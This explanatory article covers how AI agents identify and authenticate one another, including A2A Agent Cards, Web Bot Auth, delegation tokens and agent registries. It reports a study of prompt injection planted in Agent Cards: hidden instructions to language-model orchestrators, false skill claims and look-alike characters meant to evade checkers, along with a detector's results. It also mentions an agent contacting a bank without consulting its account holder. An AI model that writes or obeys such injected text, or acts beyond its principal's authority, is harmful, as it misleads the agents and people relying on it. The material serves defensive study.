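# How AI agents identify one another when declaring identity is optional

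## What does it mean for one agent to identify another?

Agent identification is how one AI agent establishes who or what another agent is. An AI agent is a software system or robot that pursues a goal with little step-by-step human direction, by taking actions such as booking a flight, filing a complaint or carrying a pallet across a warehouse. An agent's operator is the company or person that runs it, and its principal is the person or organisation it acts for. These are often different, as when a traveller (the principal) uses an assistant run by a technology company (the operator).

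Agents increasingly deal with other agents that nobody chose for them in advance, in online markets, in chains of delegated work, on the open web and in physical space. People dealing with strangers rely on faces, voices and identity documents. An agent that exists only as software has no body to recognise, and anyone who holds a copy of its model can run many copies at once (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026, *AI Identity*). In most of these settings, the agent can also choose to declare nothing about itself.

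A hotel's buying agent might be told to buy 200 towels for at most $2,000 and find three selling agents with towels at an acceptable price. One sends a digitally signed description of itself, another sends a similar description without a signature, and the third quotes a price but declares nothing about itself. The meaning of "who is this?" determines what the buyer has to find out about each seller before it pays.

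### The questions inside "who is this?"

The phrase covers at least six questions:

- Is it an AI or a person? Either answer leaves open whom it works for.
- Which underlying model does it run on? The model is the trained artefact, for instance a particular version of GPT or Claude. Two sellers may run on the same model while their operators have given them opposite instructions.
- Which running instance is it? One configuration, with the same model, instructions and tools, can run as thousands of copies at the same moment. If one copy took the hotel's money, a description that fits all of them does not single it out.
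- Which operator runs it? The operator is the party to call when the agent malfunctions, and usually the one that can stop it.
- Which principal does it act for? A sales platform may run agents for hundreds of towel makers, so the platform's name does not settle who owes the towels.
- What may it do? A selling agent may have authority to quote prices and none to conclude a sale.

American banks faced most of these questions at once in October 2026. Customers were giving personal AI agents their usernames and passwords, according to CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*, which relied on reporting by Axios. The evidence is thin in places, since much of it comes from unnamed bank sources and Morgan Stanley said it had seen no such activity. A bank can tell from a correct password which account it is dealing with, but not whether a person or a program typed the password.

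A bank that detects a program may still not know which one it is. Mother Jones' *Banks are struggling to protect customers from their own AI agents* (2026) cites the Axios report, in which a senior bank official said that banks have difficulty telling agents apart and distinguishing an agent the customer authorised from one that has gone rogue. Even if the bank can identify the product, the customer might not have asked for the particular action. In one example, an agent called a bank with a complaint without first consulting the account holder. If the customer did ask, the agent still lacks the bank's permission at most banks, which require a human to log in. David Sacks, the White House AI czar, described most of this activity as "user-authorized", while the banks called it unauthorised. Both descriptions can be true, because the customer had granted permission and the bank had not.

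Not every case requires all six answers. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) gives several reasons for identifying an agent, including assigning liability, serving it better and keeping out malicious requests. She argues that each calls for different information, and that some may not call for identification at all.

Legal scholars disagree about how far down the list the law has to go. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) distinguishes "thin" identity, which ties an AI's action to a human principal, from "thick" identity, which separates one AI agent from another as a lasting unit with coherent goals of its own. It imagines a household assistant that spawns seventeen copies of itself to fix a slow internet connection and works with agents from several other companies. Months later, investigators find that the home network has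 been using a defence contractor's access point. One agent in the chain had approved a network route under the name "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)". No one will claim it, and the name doesn't help investigators trace it, despite including a build number. The paper also quotes an older view from the law professor Jack Balkin, that the key question is how to divide rights and duties among human beings. On that view, thin identity would be enough. Arbel and colleagues answer that agents already make decisions no human reviews, so the law will also need to penalise the right agent. The hotel needs only thin identity to demand a refund, but it would need something thicker to know whether next month's seller is the same agent that cheated it.

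### Names, keys and permissions

An identifier is a name or number that picks out one agent. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Glossary* adds that it must be unique within a given context. That makes it useful for keeping records, but anyone can repeat another agent's identifier. According to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), an agent's identity is often just a client ID, a string that marks the application making a request and carries little information about the agent behind it.

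Authentication tests a claimed name by requiring the claimant to prove that it controls something tied to that name, such as a key. Authorisation is the separate decision about what the claimant may do. NIST wrote its definitions for people, but the distinction also applies to agents. As Flanagan observes, knowing which software is making a request helps very little in deciding whether to allow it, and a service can sometimes confirm that an agent has authority without learning who gave it.

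In an invented example from Biometric Update's *Indicio*, a household assistant redeems 120,000 of a woman's air miles without her permission. Her husband may have asked it about a flight, or someone may have hijacked the account. If the assistant had its own key, the airline could tell which agent redeemed the miles but still not know who gave the order. The example comes from a webinar by Indicio, which sells an identity product, but the reasoning does not depend on the product.

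The kind of secret an agent uses to prove its identity also matters. Anyone who has a password or an API key (a string that gives programs access to a service) can use it, and using it requires revealing it. For that reason, NIST's *Back to the Future* warns that static API keys do not prove identity.

With a digital signature, the secret stays with its owner. The signer has two long numbers that a program generates together: a private key, which is the secret, and a public key. To sign a file, the signer's software condenses it into a short digest, using a procedure whose output changes when the file changes, and then computes the signature from the digest and the private key. The receiver makes its own digest of the file that arrived and uses the public key to check the signature against it. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023) explains that anyone can check a signature but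 only the holder of the private key can create one. According to NIST's *Digital Signatures*, a successful check assures the receiver that the claimed signatory signed the information and that nobody has changed it since.

That assurance holds only if the owner alone has the secret key, since a thief who has it can sign just as well. The buyer also needs the right public key. If the towel seller supplies the key along with the description, a successful check shows only that whoever signed the description had a pair of keys, which anyone can make in a moment. A credential can help with this. It is a statement about an agent, signed by an issuer, that others can check. In a public-key certificate, for example, an issuer the buyer already trusts states that a certain public key belongs to a certain name.

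A signature does not stop copying either. A dishonest seller can take an honest seller's signed description, signature included, and send it as its own. The buyer can catch this by sending a number it has never used before and asking the seller to sign it, which the dishonest seller cannot do without the honest seller's secret key. Neither the signature nor this test shows whether the description is true, since a company can sign a false statement about its towels.

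### *IDs for AI Systems*

Much of the present discussion starts from *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), by Chan, Kolt and colleagues. The paper's premise is that people may know they are dealing with an AI system without knowing which one it is or whom to contact when it causes harm.

"IDs for AI Systems" proposes attaching an ID to an instance, meaning one user's run of interaction with a system, roughly a single chat session. It compares this ID to an aircraft's tail number, which identifies one plane and can be used to look up its maintenance history. The paper argues for identifying instances because two sessions with the same system can behave differently if the users give different instructions or an attacker hijacks one of them. Instances can be hard to keep track of, though. Under the paper's definition, a user creates a new instance just by asking a chatbot to regenerate its answer. A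 user can also combine two company-run instances into a private system that neither company can detect.

The ID contains an identifier and a set of attributes. The identifier could combine a string for the system with a string for the instance. Attributes are any information relevant to the instance, such as past incidents, test results, its operator's standing instructions, or the other instances it created. For a first trial, Chan and colleagues suggest three attributes: the system card (the developer's published description of the system), a database of incidents, and the IDs of the instance's ancestors and descendants.

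The paper proposes such IDs for governments, the services through which agents act, and anyone deciding whether to deal with an AI system, including other agents. In one example, a shopping agent malfunctions and starts spamming discussion forums. Each forum can block it on its own, but a shared ID lets them all report the same agent to the company that runs it. In another, an agent creates sub-agents to make scam calls, and investigators follow the linked IDs back to the parent. The paper acknowledges that police could trace internet addresses instead, so IDs might only save them time.

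A receiver can trust an ID only if it hasn't been altered since its author created it, the named author really did create it, it belongs to the instance presenting it, and the receiver trusts that author. Chan and colleagues think existing technology could protect against attacks on the first three conditions: encrypted connections against tampering, signatures against forgery, and a verifiable link between an ID and an agent's outputs against attaching a genuine ID to the wrong agent. They set aside whether the author can be trusted and whether the ID is accurate. An ID that passes every check can still point to outdated information. They note that, as of April 2024, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating its system card.

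Their three suggested attributes don't include what the principal has permitted, but later proposals give this a prominent place. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) proposes an identity record that names the instance, the operator, the human or process that authorised the agent, the tools it can use, and the scope and duration of its authority. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for enough information to establish which agent did what, on whose behalf and with what authorisation. The change makes sense for agents that spend money. An incident record helps a hotel decide whether to deal with a seller, but the sale may still fail if the seller had no authority to make it.

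### Declaration, sensing and inference

In declaration, the counterpart, which is the other agent in the interaction, gives the receiver an ID. If the counterpart has a body or a transmitter, the receiver can also use sensing, which means measuring its shape, position, movement or radio signal. Or it can use inference, working out what it is dealing with from the counterpart's wording, the timing of its answers or the traces of its device. Seon, a fraud-prevention company, claims that its product identifies 17 named agents and can recognise agents that do not declare themselves, according to Biometric Update's *AWS, Seon and Authsignal introduce new tools to identify, authenticate AI agents*.

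No method of identification answers every question about an agent. A robot's camera can establish which machine is in front of it without establishing who owns that machine. Writing style and timing may reveal an agent's model, but that doesn't identify the operator, because two operators can use the same model. Permission almost always has to be declared, because it depends on what a principal decided, and an agent's appearance or writing reveals little about that decision. Even a well-made declaration may omit permission. Web Bot Auth, a protocol in development at the Internet Engineering Task Force, lets a website verify an agent's provider from signed requests, but it does not establish whether the user authorised a particular action.

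Some proposals therefore combine several ways of identifying an agent. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) would use a fingerprint of the agent's algorithm, a fingerprint of its behaviour, its cryptographic keys and a record of who is liable for it. Otsuka and colleagues go further and define AI identity as the continuing relationship between what an agent is declared to be and what others observe it to do. Under that definition, a buyer never quite finishes identifying a seller, because a declaration that was true may stop matching the seller's behaviour after an attacker gives it new instructions.

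### Where identification is optional

An agent can leave its identity undeclared for innocent reasons as well as guilty ones. In the scheme of Chan and colleagues, the company that runs an agent issues its ID, so people who run agents on their own hardware, or choose a company that issues no IDs, can go without one. Chan and colleagues accept this and recommend that services continue to admit agents without IDs, perhaps with limits on how much they can do.

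An agent can also declare an identity without proving it. A request to a service may include the name of an AI system, but any attacker can write the same name. Under the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol, agents publish a description file called an Agent Card, which their operators don't have to sign.

The receiver also might not check. Chan and colleagues compare this with people who ignore warning signs on websites, and suggest that software could do the checking, much as browsers reject sites with invalid certificates. This option undermines the others, because if the hotel's agent never checks signatures, the honest towel seller gains nothing from signing, and an impostor with a copied name looks just as credible.

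Official standards work in the United States began with settings where agents have less choice about declaring their identity. The concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) outlined a NIST project on agents inside companies, where the company has more control. The initial effort left out external agents from untrusted sources, and the hotel's problem mostly involves such agents. After about 650 responses, NIST decided to look at consumer uses too, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*.

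### What the buyer needs before it pays

Before it pays for the towels, the buying agent needs to know who will be responsible for delivering them, whether the agent it is dealing with is authorized to agree to this price on that party's behalf, and whether the payment details belong to the same party. It hardly matters whether a person is typing the replies. Which AI model the seller uses also matters less than those three facts, unless the buyer is about to share sensitive data with a system that is easy to hijack.

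When the seller signs, the buyer can start from the signature. The buyer needs a public key it has reason to trust, a credential that ties the key to a company, and a freshly signed number showing that the agent in the conversation holds the secret key. The buyer must also confirm the agent's authority and the payment details, unless the signed text covers them.

The unsigned seller may accurately give the name and address of a real towel company. But anyone could have copied those from the company's website, so the buyer needs confirmation from outside the conversation, for instance from the company itself, using contact details the buyer found independently.

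The silent seller has given the buyer no claim to test. The buyer can ask for one, try to infer what it is dealing with, or arrange the purchase so that a wrong guess does little harm. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026) advises organisations to limit the harm when software arrives with no evidence of who sent it, and suggests spending caps, a fresh confirmation from the person, a receipt and a way to undo the action. For an order of 200 towels, paying after delivery and inspection might be enough protection, and the hotel could complete the purchase without learning which agent sold them.

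## How can an agent declare its identity and prove it?

An agent that wants others to identify it needs a statement about itself and a way to prove that the statement is its own. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) sets a format for the statement. Google published A2A in April 2025 and donated it to the Linux Foundation that June, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts it. Google's *A year of open collaboration* (2026) reports that the first stable version, 1.0, was released in March 2026.

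In A2A, agents that offer work describe themselves in an Agent Card. The client, the agent asking for the work, does not need a card. It proves its identity in other ways, such as logging in or signing its requests.

### What an Agent Card contains

The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* requires any agent that accepts work through A2A to make a card available. The card is usually a file called agent-card.json at a fixed path on the operator's web domain, so a client that knows the domain can find it directly. A client can also get the card from a directory of agents or from a preconfigured address.

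Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026), in *We Have All the Cards*, count fourteen fields in version 1.0, of which eight are required. An invented towel seller called Harbour Linen might fill in the eight like this:

| Required field | What it holds | Harbour Linen's entry |
|---|---|---|
| name | The agent's name | Harbour Linen sales agent |
| description | Free text about its purpose | Sells towels and bed linen to hotels |
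| version | The agent's own version number | 2.1 |
| supportedInterfaces | The addresses where it takes requests, with the protocol for each | One address on the company's domain |
| capabilities | Optional features it supports | Can send live updates on an order |
| defaultInputModes | Formats it accepts | Plain text |
| defaultOutputModes | Formats it returns | Plain text |
| skills | What it can do, each with an ID, name, description and tags | Quote a price; take an order |

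The `provider` field, which names the company behind the agent, is optional, as are the fields for login requirements and signatures. None of the fourteen fields is set aside for the underlying model or the principal. A card can therefore meet the specification without identifying who owes the buyer the towels.

Anyone who fetches a public card can also see everything in it. The specification lets an agent keep a longer version for clients that have logged in. *Agent-SD-JWT* (2026), an individual proposal submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), would let an agent hide parts of its card.

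### Signing and checking a card

Cards are written in JSON, a text format that allows fields in any order and with any spacing between them. For example, `{"name": "Towel agent", "description": ""}` and `{"description":"","name":"Towel agent"}` mean the same thing, but a signature made on one would fail on the other. Both sides therefore convert the card to a canonical form, a single agreed way of writing it, before they sign or check it. The second version above is in canonical form, with its fields in alphabetical order and no spare spaces.

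To sign a card, the operator's software takes these steps:

1. It leaves out the `signatures` field, because a signature cannot cover itself, and drops most fields that hold only a default value.
2. It puts the rest into canonical form.
3. It writes a short header that names the signing method and the ID of the key. The header can also give a web address where clients can find the public key.
4. It signs the header and the card together with the private key, and adds the result to the `signatures` field.

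The client then works through the same material from the other end:

1. It takes a signature from the card and reads the header.
2. It gets the public key, either from the address in the header or from its own store of trusted keys.
3. It removes the `signatures` field from the card that arrived and rebuilds the canonical form.
4. It checks the signature against that text. If anyone has changed the seller's address or description since the signing, the check fails.
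5. It decides whether to trust the signer.

The fifth step is the hardest to automate, and the specification includes little guidance on it beyond allowing clients to keep a store of trusted keys. A forger can write a card in Harbour Linen's name, sign it with a new key, and link to the public key on the forger's own server. The first four steps would still succeed. To catch the forgery, the buyer has to notice that the key did not come from Harbour Linen's domain, which it must have learned from a source other than the card.

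If the buyer fetches the card directly from Harbour Linen's domain over an encrypted connection, it already knows that the card came from whoever controls the domain's web server. A signature is most useful when the card arrives by another route, such as a directory or another agent. It can also help if someone breaks into the web server, provided the company keeps its signing key elsewhere and the buyer already has the matching public key.

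### Nobody has to sign

The A2A specification makes signing optional ("Agent Cards MAY be digitally signed") and recommends that clients check signatures ("Clients SHOULD verify at least one signature before trusting an Agent Card"). In internet standards, SHOULD marks a recommendation that an implementer can set aside for good reason, so an operator can publish an unsigned card, and a client can accept a signed card without checking it, and both still comply.

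AG2's *Card Signing*, part of the documentation for a framework for building agents, describes signing and checking cards as separate options that a developer has to turn on. It explains that the client relies on the card for the address to call and the login method to use. If these options are off, someone who substitutes a false card can send the client's requests to another machine or remove a login requirement.

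### Proving that the agent now speaking owns the card

Suppose a selling agent contacts the hotel's agent through a marketplace chat and sends Harbour Linen's signed card. The sender may have copied the card, as with any signed description.

One remedy is for the hotel's agent to leave the chat and connect to the address in the card, which an impostor cannot change without breaking the signature. The agent should then check the server's certificate, as the specification recommends. TLS, the encryption used for secure web connections, requires the server to prove that it holds the private key matching its certificate by using that key on data from the connection. The hotel can then be confident that it has reached Harbour Linen's server, although this doesn't show that the agent in the chat worked for Harbour Linen.

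If the hotel wants to stay in the chat, it can challenge the seller to sign a fresh number. However, the impostor can pose as a customer, pass the hotel's number to the real Harbour Linen agent, and return the signed answer to the hotel. To prevent this, Harbour Linen's agent should sign the number together with the terms of the sale and the name of the customer it believes it is dealing with. The hotel could then reject the answer because it names a different customer.

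Sometimes the seller needs to know who is calling. In ordinary TLS, only the server has to present a certificate. In mutual TLS, the client also presents one and proves that it holds the matching private key. Agent Cards can specify mutual TLS, as well as various kinds of passwords, according to *A2A security*, a guide from Tyk, which sells software for managing such connections.

Mutual TLS protects a single connection, and large services often end that connection at an intermediary that passes requests on. The server behind it then has to rely on the intermediary to identify the caller. Signing the request avoids this problem because the signature travels with the request. An IETF draft announced by Sheffer (2026) uses signed requests between programs inside organisations for this reason.

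### Web Bot Auth

Web Bot Auth uses signed requests on the open web, where the site and the agent may never have dealt with each other. Meunier and Major (2026), of Cloudflare and Google, set out the protocol in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*. Websites now recognise agents mostly by the name in the User-Agent header, which anyone can copy, or by IP address, which can mislead when the agent's operator rents machines from a cloud company. An agent could instead share a secret with each website, but it would have to arrange this separately with every one.

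The protocol works as follows:

1. The operator publishes its public keys in a file at a web address it controls, usually at a fixed path on its domain.
2. For each request, the agent signs a short text. The text must include the domain of the website it is contacting and the address that leads to its own keys. It also includes the time of signing, an expiry time and the ID of the key. Meunier and Major recommend an expiry of no more than 24 hours.
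3. The agent sends the request with three extra headers, which hold the signature, the list of what it covers, and the address for the keys.
4. The website fetches the keys from that address, unless it already has a recent copy, and picks the one with the matching ID.
5. It rebuilds the signed text from the request it received and checks the signature and the expiry time.
6. It decides what to do with the request under its own rules.

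The website has to store each key together with the address that published it. If it looked up keys by ID alone, an attacker could visit under its own address, so that the website stores the attacker's key, and later sign with the same key while giving Harbour Linen's address. The website would accept the signature and record the visit as Harbour Linen's. Harbour Linen couldn't detect this, because the website would never have contacted its server.

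A website can also refuse an unsigned request and ask the agent for a signature that includes a new number the site has chosen. The signed text also names the website, so a dishonest site can't reuse the signature on another site.

A valid signature ties the request to a web address and a key. According to Meunier and Major, it does not show who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether anyone authorised the request. But it lets a website recognise an agent that keeps the same address, even after the agent changes its keys.

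If a key is stolen, the operator can only remove the key from its file and wait for each website to fetch a new copy, because the protocol has no way to notify websites of the theft. The example file in the draft lets websites keep their copy for a day, so a thief could use the key for up to a day after the operator removes it.

As of September 2026, Web Bot Auth is a work in progress. The IETF's working group took over the proposal on 1 September. The current draft, which is intended to become a formal internet standard, expires on 5 March 2027 unless a new version replaces it. Web Bot Auth relies on a general method of signing web requests that was published in February 2024. Developers have already written software for Web Bot Auth, but most web requests still carry no signature. The working group is also considering a separate proposal for anonymous bot authentication. The IETF (2026)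 agenda for July allotted equal time to that proposal and the signing draft.

### A replay, step by step

An attacker who cannot make a signature may be able to reuse one. Suppose the hotel's buying agent asks a towel shop for its price list at 10:00 on Monday. The agent signs only the minimum (the shop's domain and the address for the agent's keys) and sets the signature to expire at 10:00 on Tuesday.

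The connection is encrypted, but the shop's software writes incoming requests to a log. At 10:05 someone with access to the log copies the three headers and attaches them to a new request, an order for 5,000 towels in the hotel's name. The order passes the shop's signature check because the domain is right, the key is the hotel's and the expiry time is almost a day away.

Both the hotel's agent and the shop followed the protocol. Meunier and Major warn that a signature covering only the domain works for any request to that domain until it expires. They recommend that agents also sign the type of request and the page it is for. The copied signature would then work only for the price list.

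Orders need more protection. If the hotel's agent signs an order but not its contents, the attacker can change 200 towels to 5,000 and send the altered order to the same page. The agent can prevent this by including a digest of the contents in the signed text. The protocol does not require the digest, because most automated requests have no contents and computing a digest would slow down those that do.

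Even then, the attacker can send an exact copy of the order, and the hotel may receive 400 towels. The shop can prevent this by requiring a number in each signed order and rejecting any order that reuses a number. All the shop's servers have to share the list of used numbers, or the attacker can send the copy to a server that hasn't received the original.

### Stating who gave permission

Even a signature that nobody can reuse doesn't prove that the hotel agreed to the purchase. Web Bot Auth does not cover delegation. In one example from the draft, Alice's agent signs a request and passes it to a remote browser, which adds its own signature and sends it to the website. The website can confirm that the browser forwarded a request carrying the agent's signature, but not that the agent authorised the browser to act for it.

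A delegation token can supply the missing statement. It is a signed text in which an issuer, such as the hotel's login service, records what the hotel has allowed. For the towel purchase it could contain:

- the principal, which is the hotel;
- the agent, picked out by its public key;
- the permitted action, which is buying towels;
- the limit, which is $2,000;
- the expiry time, which is 18:00 on Friday.

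The seller checks the issuer's signature and the expiry time, and checks that the order matches the permitted action and stays within the limit. It also has to confirm that the issuer is authorized to speak for the hotel. Finally, it asks the buying agent to sign something with the key named in the token. Without that last check, anyone who copied the token could spend the hotel's money.

A2A relies mostly on existing login systems to establish identity. A client gets its credentials outside the protocol, and the receiving agent decides what to allow, sometimes using scopes, which are named permissions in a token. If an agent needs further permission partway through a task, it can pause and ask its client, which can pass the request to its own client. A credential that returns through the same agents is exposed to each of them. The A2A specification therefore recommends tying it to the agent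 that asked for it, so that the others can't use it.

If the buying agent hires a second agent to compare prices, it should give that agent a token that only allows it to ask for quotes, rather than its own token, which allows purchases. A seller that receives a request from the second agent can follow the tokens back to the hotel and check that no step added a permission.

Some limits are hard for a seller to enforce alone. The buying agent could place a $1,500 order with each of two sellers, and each seller would see an order within the $2,000 limit. To prevent this, the sellers would have to check a shared record of spending, or the hotel's bank would have to enforce the total. A token also doesn't show that the agent understood its instructions. If the token permits "linen" rather than towels, the seller has no reason to refuse an order for 200 bath mats at $9 each, which is within the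 price limit.

### What researchers found in deployed Agent Cards

Guirao Aguilera and colleagues checked 36.1 million registered domains from a March 2026 index of the public web for Agent Cards and found 310 valid ones, or about one per 116,000 domains. The search would have missed agents that companies use internally or list only in directories, so it provides little evidence of how widely companies use A2A in private.

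The study does not report how many of the 310 cards were signed or how many of the agents required a login, so it can't show whether operators use the optional protections.

Its main concern is the text of the cards. An orchestrator, an agent that assigns work to other agents, typically gives the descriptions to a language model, which then chooses whom to hire. The operator of a card can write those descriptions to influence the model. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues identify ten kinds of manipulation and sort them into three categories:

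- Some cards try to influence the choice directly, with hidden instructions or unsupported claims to be the best.
- Others misrepresent what the agent can do, for example by listing skills it doesn't have.
- A third category tries to get past automated checks, for example by using look-alike characters or burying an instruction in a long description.

Two people read all 310 cards independently and agreed on 300 of them. After discussing the rest, they classified 282 cards as benign, 27 as suspicious and 1 as malicious. The malicious card, for a cryptocurrency agent, contained the statement that "Einstein should be the top recommendation" for certain tasks. The two readers assessed only the text of the cards, and nobody tested whether the agents behaved as described, so an agent with a benign card could still be dishonest.

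The researchers also built a checker called SECCARD. It first confirms that a card has the required fields, then applies fixed rules to detect warning signs such as invisible characters or suspicious addresses. In a separate step, a language model reads the card and labels it benign, suspicious or malicious. The model has no tools or memory, so a card that manipulates it can only make it give the wrong label.

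To test the language model, the researchers took 60 benign cards from the 310 and made ten altered copies of each, one for each kind of manipulation. The best of nine models, GPT-5.5, caught 97.0% of the 600 altered cards and wrongly flagged one of the 60 originals (1.7%). With so few originals, the true rate of false flags could easily be several times higher.

The results on the 310 real cards were weaker. GPT-5.5 caught 25 (89.3%) of the 28 cards that people had labelled suspicious or malicious and wrongly flagged 14 (5.0%) of the 282 benign ones, so more than a third of its warnings were false alarms. Results varied widely between models. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught all 28 but also flagged 45.7% of the benign cards. Mistral Nemo, a small model that anyone can download, caught only 33.7% of the altered cards in the first test.

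These figures describe how well models recognise manipulative text. The study didn't measure how often such text leads an orchestrator to choose the wrong agent, so it's unclear how much harm the checker would prevent. It also didn't test attackers who revise their cards until the checker accepts them, which a determined attacker would probably do.

### What a valid signature settles

A validly signed card can still be false, so signatures and checkers like SECCARD address different problems. The table lists what a buyer learns from a valid signature and where it could look for the rest.

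| Question | Answer from a valid signature | What else could help |
|---|---|---|
| Did someone with the private key sign this card? | Yes | Checking that the key has not expired or been withdrawn |
| Has the text changed since the signing? | No | Nothing more needed |
| Does the key belong to the named company? | Open | A key from the company's own domain, or a credential from a trusted issuer |
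| Does the agent now speaking hold the key? | Open | A fresh challenge, mutual TLS or signed requests |
| May the agent make this deal? | Open | A delegation token |
| Can the agent do what the card claims? | Open | A small trial order, or experience from earlier deals |
| Which model does it run on? | Open | Clues from its wording and timing |
| Does its operator intend to deal honestly? | Open | Past conduct, or payment after delivery to limit the loss |

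## What does a registry add, and can it stop one operator from posing as many agents?

After checking the signature on an Agent Card, a buyer still has to decide whether the signing key belongs to the company named in the card. A registry, a searchable directory of agents, can help by linking the key to the company independently of the seller. Buyers can also learn from it when an operator has withdrawn an agent.

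It is much harder for a registry to show that two entries belong to different operators. The hotel might ask three towel sellers for quotes, pick the lowest, and never learn that all three came from one company. This is a Sybil attack, in which one operator poses as many independent agents.

### Registering an agent with the Agent Name Service

The Agent Name Service (ANS) ties each agent to a domain name. Courtney, Narajala and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)*, set out the procedure in a draft they submitted to the IETF in April 2026. Suppose Harbour Linen wants to register version 2.1.0 of its sales agent. The agent's name in ANS would be `ans://v2.1.0.sales.harbourlinen.example`, which combines the version number with the agent's domain. Registration would go as follows:

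1. Harbour Linen generates a key pair. It sends the registration authority, the organisation that admits agents, the domain, the version number, at least one address where the agent takes requests, and a request for a certificate for its public key.
2. The authority tests whether Harbour Linen controls the domain. It issues a random value, which Harbour Linen has to publish on its web server or in the domain's records in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's address book.
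3. Harbour Linen receives two certificates. The server certificate covers the domain, as it would for any website. The identity certificate covers the full ANS name, including the version, and comes from a private issuer because industry rules forbid public issuers to put such names in their certificates.
4. The authority signs a record of the registration and adds it to a public transparency log.
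5. Harbour Linen publishes DNS records that point to the agent's description and to its entry in the log.

GoDaddy, which sells domain names, already runs a registry of this kind. According to its *ANS Developer Documentation*, the domain test and the DNS record setup are automatic for domains it manages.

A transparency log is a list that its operator can add to but cannot change without detection. Software makes a digest of each entry, combines the digests in pairs, and repeats this until a single digest remains, which the log's operator signs. A change to any old entry would change that final digest. To prove that Harbour Linen's entry is in the log, the operator supplies the other digests needed to compute the final one from that entry, about 30 in a log with a billion entries. Another kind of proof shows that today's log contains everything in last week's log.

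The log is most useful when the registration authority is careless or dishonest. If the authority admits an impostor under Harbour Linen's domain, the entry is public, and Harbour Linen can find it if someone there checks the log. Courtney and colleagues acknowledge that one company may run both the authority and the log, and could then forge entries without any independent check. Their main remedy is to publish the log's final digest on a separate public ledger that the company does not control.

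An honest authority can still admit a deceptive agent. The draft begins with an example in which a payment agent is about to send $50,000 to a supplier, while an attacker has set up a look-alike domain with a valid certificate. Basic ANS registration would not expose the attacker, who controls that domain and could register an agent there. A certificate that names a verified organisation would help, as would a Legal Entity Identifier (a standard number for companies and other organisations), but both are optional.

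The version number also has to be taken on trust. Harbour Linen is supposed to register a new version whenever it changes the agent. If it replaces the underlying model without registering the change, the old certificate still works. The log records which version Harbour Linen declared and when, but not which version is running.

### Lookup, expiry and revocation

When the hotel's agent connects to the seller's domain, it can choose how much to check. The draft defines three levels:

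- At Bronze, the hotel's agent checks the server's ordinary certificate.
- At Silver, it also compares the certificate with a digest in the domain's signed DNS records.
- At Gold, it also checks the proof that the registration is in the log.

The levels describe the buyer's checks, so two buyers can reach different levels with the same seller. If the hotel's agent can't access the log, the draft lets it fall back to Silver and record the downgrade.

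ANS can identify the caller too. If Harbour Linen's agent contacts the hotel first, it can present its identity certificate through mutual TLS, and the hotel learns the agent's full ANS name.

A registration expires unless the operator renews it. The sample entry in the draft lasts seven months, and the authority repeats the domain test at each renewal. Harbour Linen can revoke the registration earlier, such as when it retires the agent. The authority must revoke it if another operator takes over the domain, and also revokes it if the domain lapses. The draft's target is for the certificate's status to show a revocation within five minutes.

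Outside monitors can report that an agent's DNS records no longer match the log. The authority must confirm the mismatch itself rather than act on one monitor's report alone. It then marks the agent as suppressed, so that directories drop it. The authority can reverse a suppression if the problem turns out to be harmless, but revocation is permanent.

A buyer can still miss a revocation. Harbour Linen can attach a receipt from the log to its agent's description, which lets buyers check the registration without contacting the log. The receipt remains valid after a revocation because the log keeps the original registration and records the revocation as a separate, later entry. The buyer can learn of the revocation only by looking up the agent's current status or asking the certificate issuer.

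### Governance and draft status

The Linux Foundation (2026), a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, announced in June that it intended to launch ANS, and launched it in November. Rudra (2026) reports in *Agent Name Service is Now Part of The Linux Foundation* that eleven organisations are involved and that a five-member technical committee oversees the project. Three of the committee's members come from GoDaddy, which has a commercial interest in a design that requires every agent to have a domain. The charter calls for an election within 12 months, after which no company may hold half or more of the seats.

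ANS isn't an internet standard. The April draft had no formal standing at the IETF and was due to expire on 15 October 2026. According to Rudra, the Linux Foundation calls the specification formalised, but the project's own site, Agent Name Service's *Verifiable identity for AI agents*, describes the published specifications as "drafts under active development". Since April, the main DNS records have changed to follow a format from another project, DNS-AID.

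ANS also has a narrower scope than the Linux Foundation suggested in its June announcement, where it wrote that ANS would let others verify an agent's permissions. According to the project's current site, ANS establishes identity, and applications decide what an agent may do.

### Badges and blockchain entries

AGNTCY, another Linux Foundation project, gives each agent an identifier and one or more badges, which are credentials that describe the agent, such as its skills or version. AGNTCY's *Identity* allows identifiers from several sources, including company login systems such as Okta and Microsoft's Entra ID, the web address of an A2A Agent Card, and decentralised identifiers, which an operator can create without asking a central body. It requires that no two agents share an identifier, but that rule doesn't stop one operator from collecting many identifiers.

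The document sets no common rule for withdrawing a badge, so withdrawal is presumably left to the issuer. AGNTCY's directory can now also check an agent's ANS identity, so an operator could use both systems.

ERC-8004 puts its registries on Ethereum and compatible blockchains, which are ledgers that many computers keep jointly so that no single party can alter them. Its authors come from the Ethereum Foundation, MetaMask, Coinbase and Google, according to Biometric Update's *No trust required with 8004, a new Ethereum protocol for trustless agents*. It has three parts:

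- The identity registry gives each agent a number, records which blockchain account owns it, and links to a file with the agent's name, description and addresses.
- The reputation registry stores ratings from clients.
- The validation registry is meant to store the results of independent checks on an agent's work.

Anyone can register an agent and leave its registration file empty. Owners can also transfer an agent's number, so a newcomer could take over a well-rated agent and its history. The Ethereum proposal *ERC-8004* states that registration can't guarantee that an agent's advertised abilities work or are benign, and that Sybil attacks can still inflate ratings.

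| | ANS | AGNTCY | ERC-8004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who admits agents? | A registration authority, after a test of domain control | Whoever issues the identifier | Nobody; anyone can register for the price of a transaction |
| Who can remove them? | The authority can revoke a registration, but the record stays in the log | Presumably the issuer | Nobody, though the owner can change the linked file |
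| What does a lookup prove? | The key's holder controlled the domain and declared this version | An issuer signed this description of this identifier | A particular blockchain account owns this entry |

### What one registry contained

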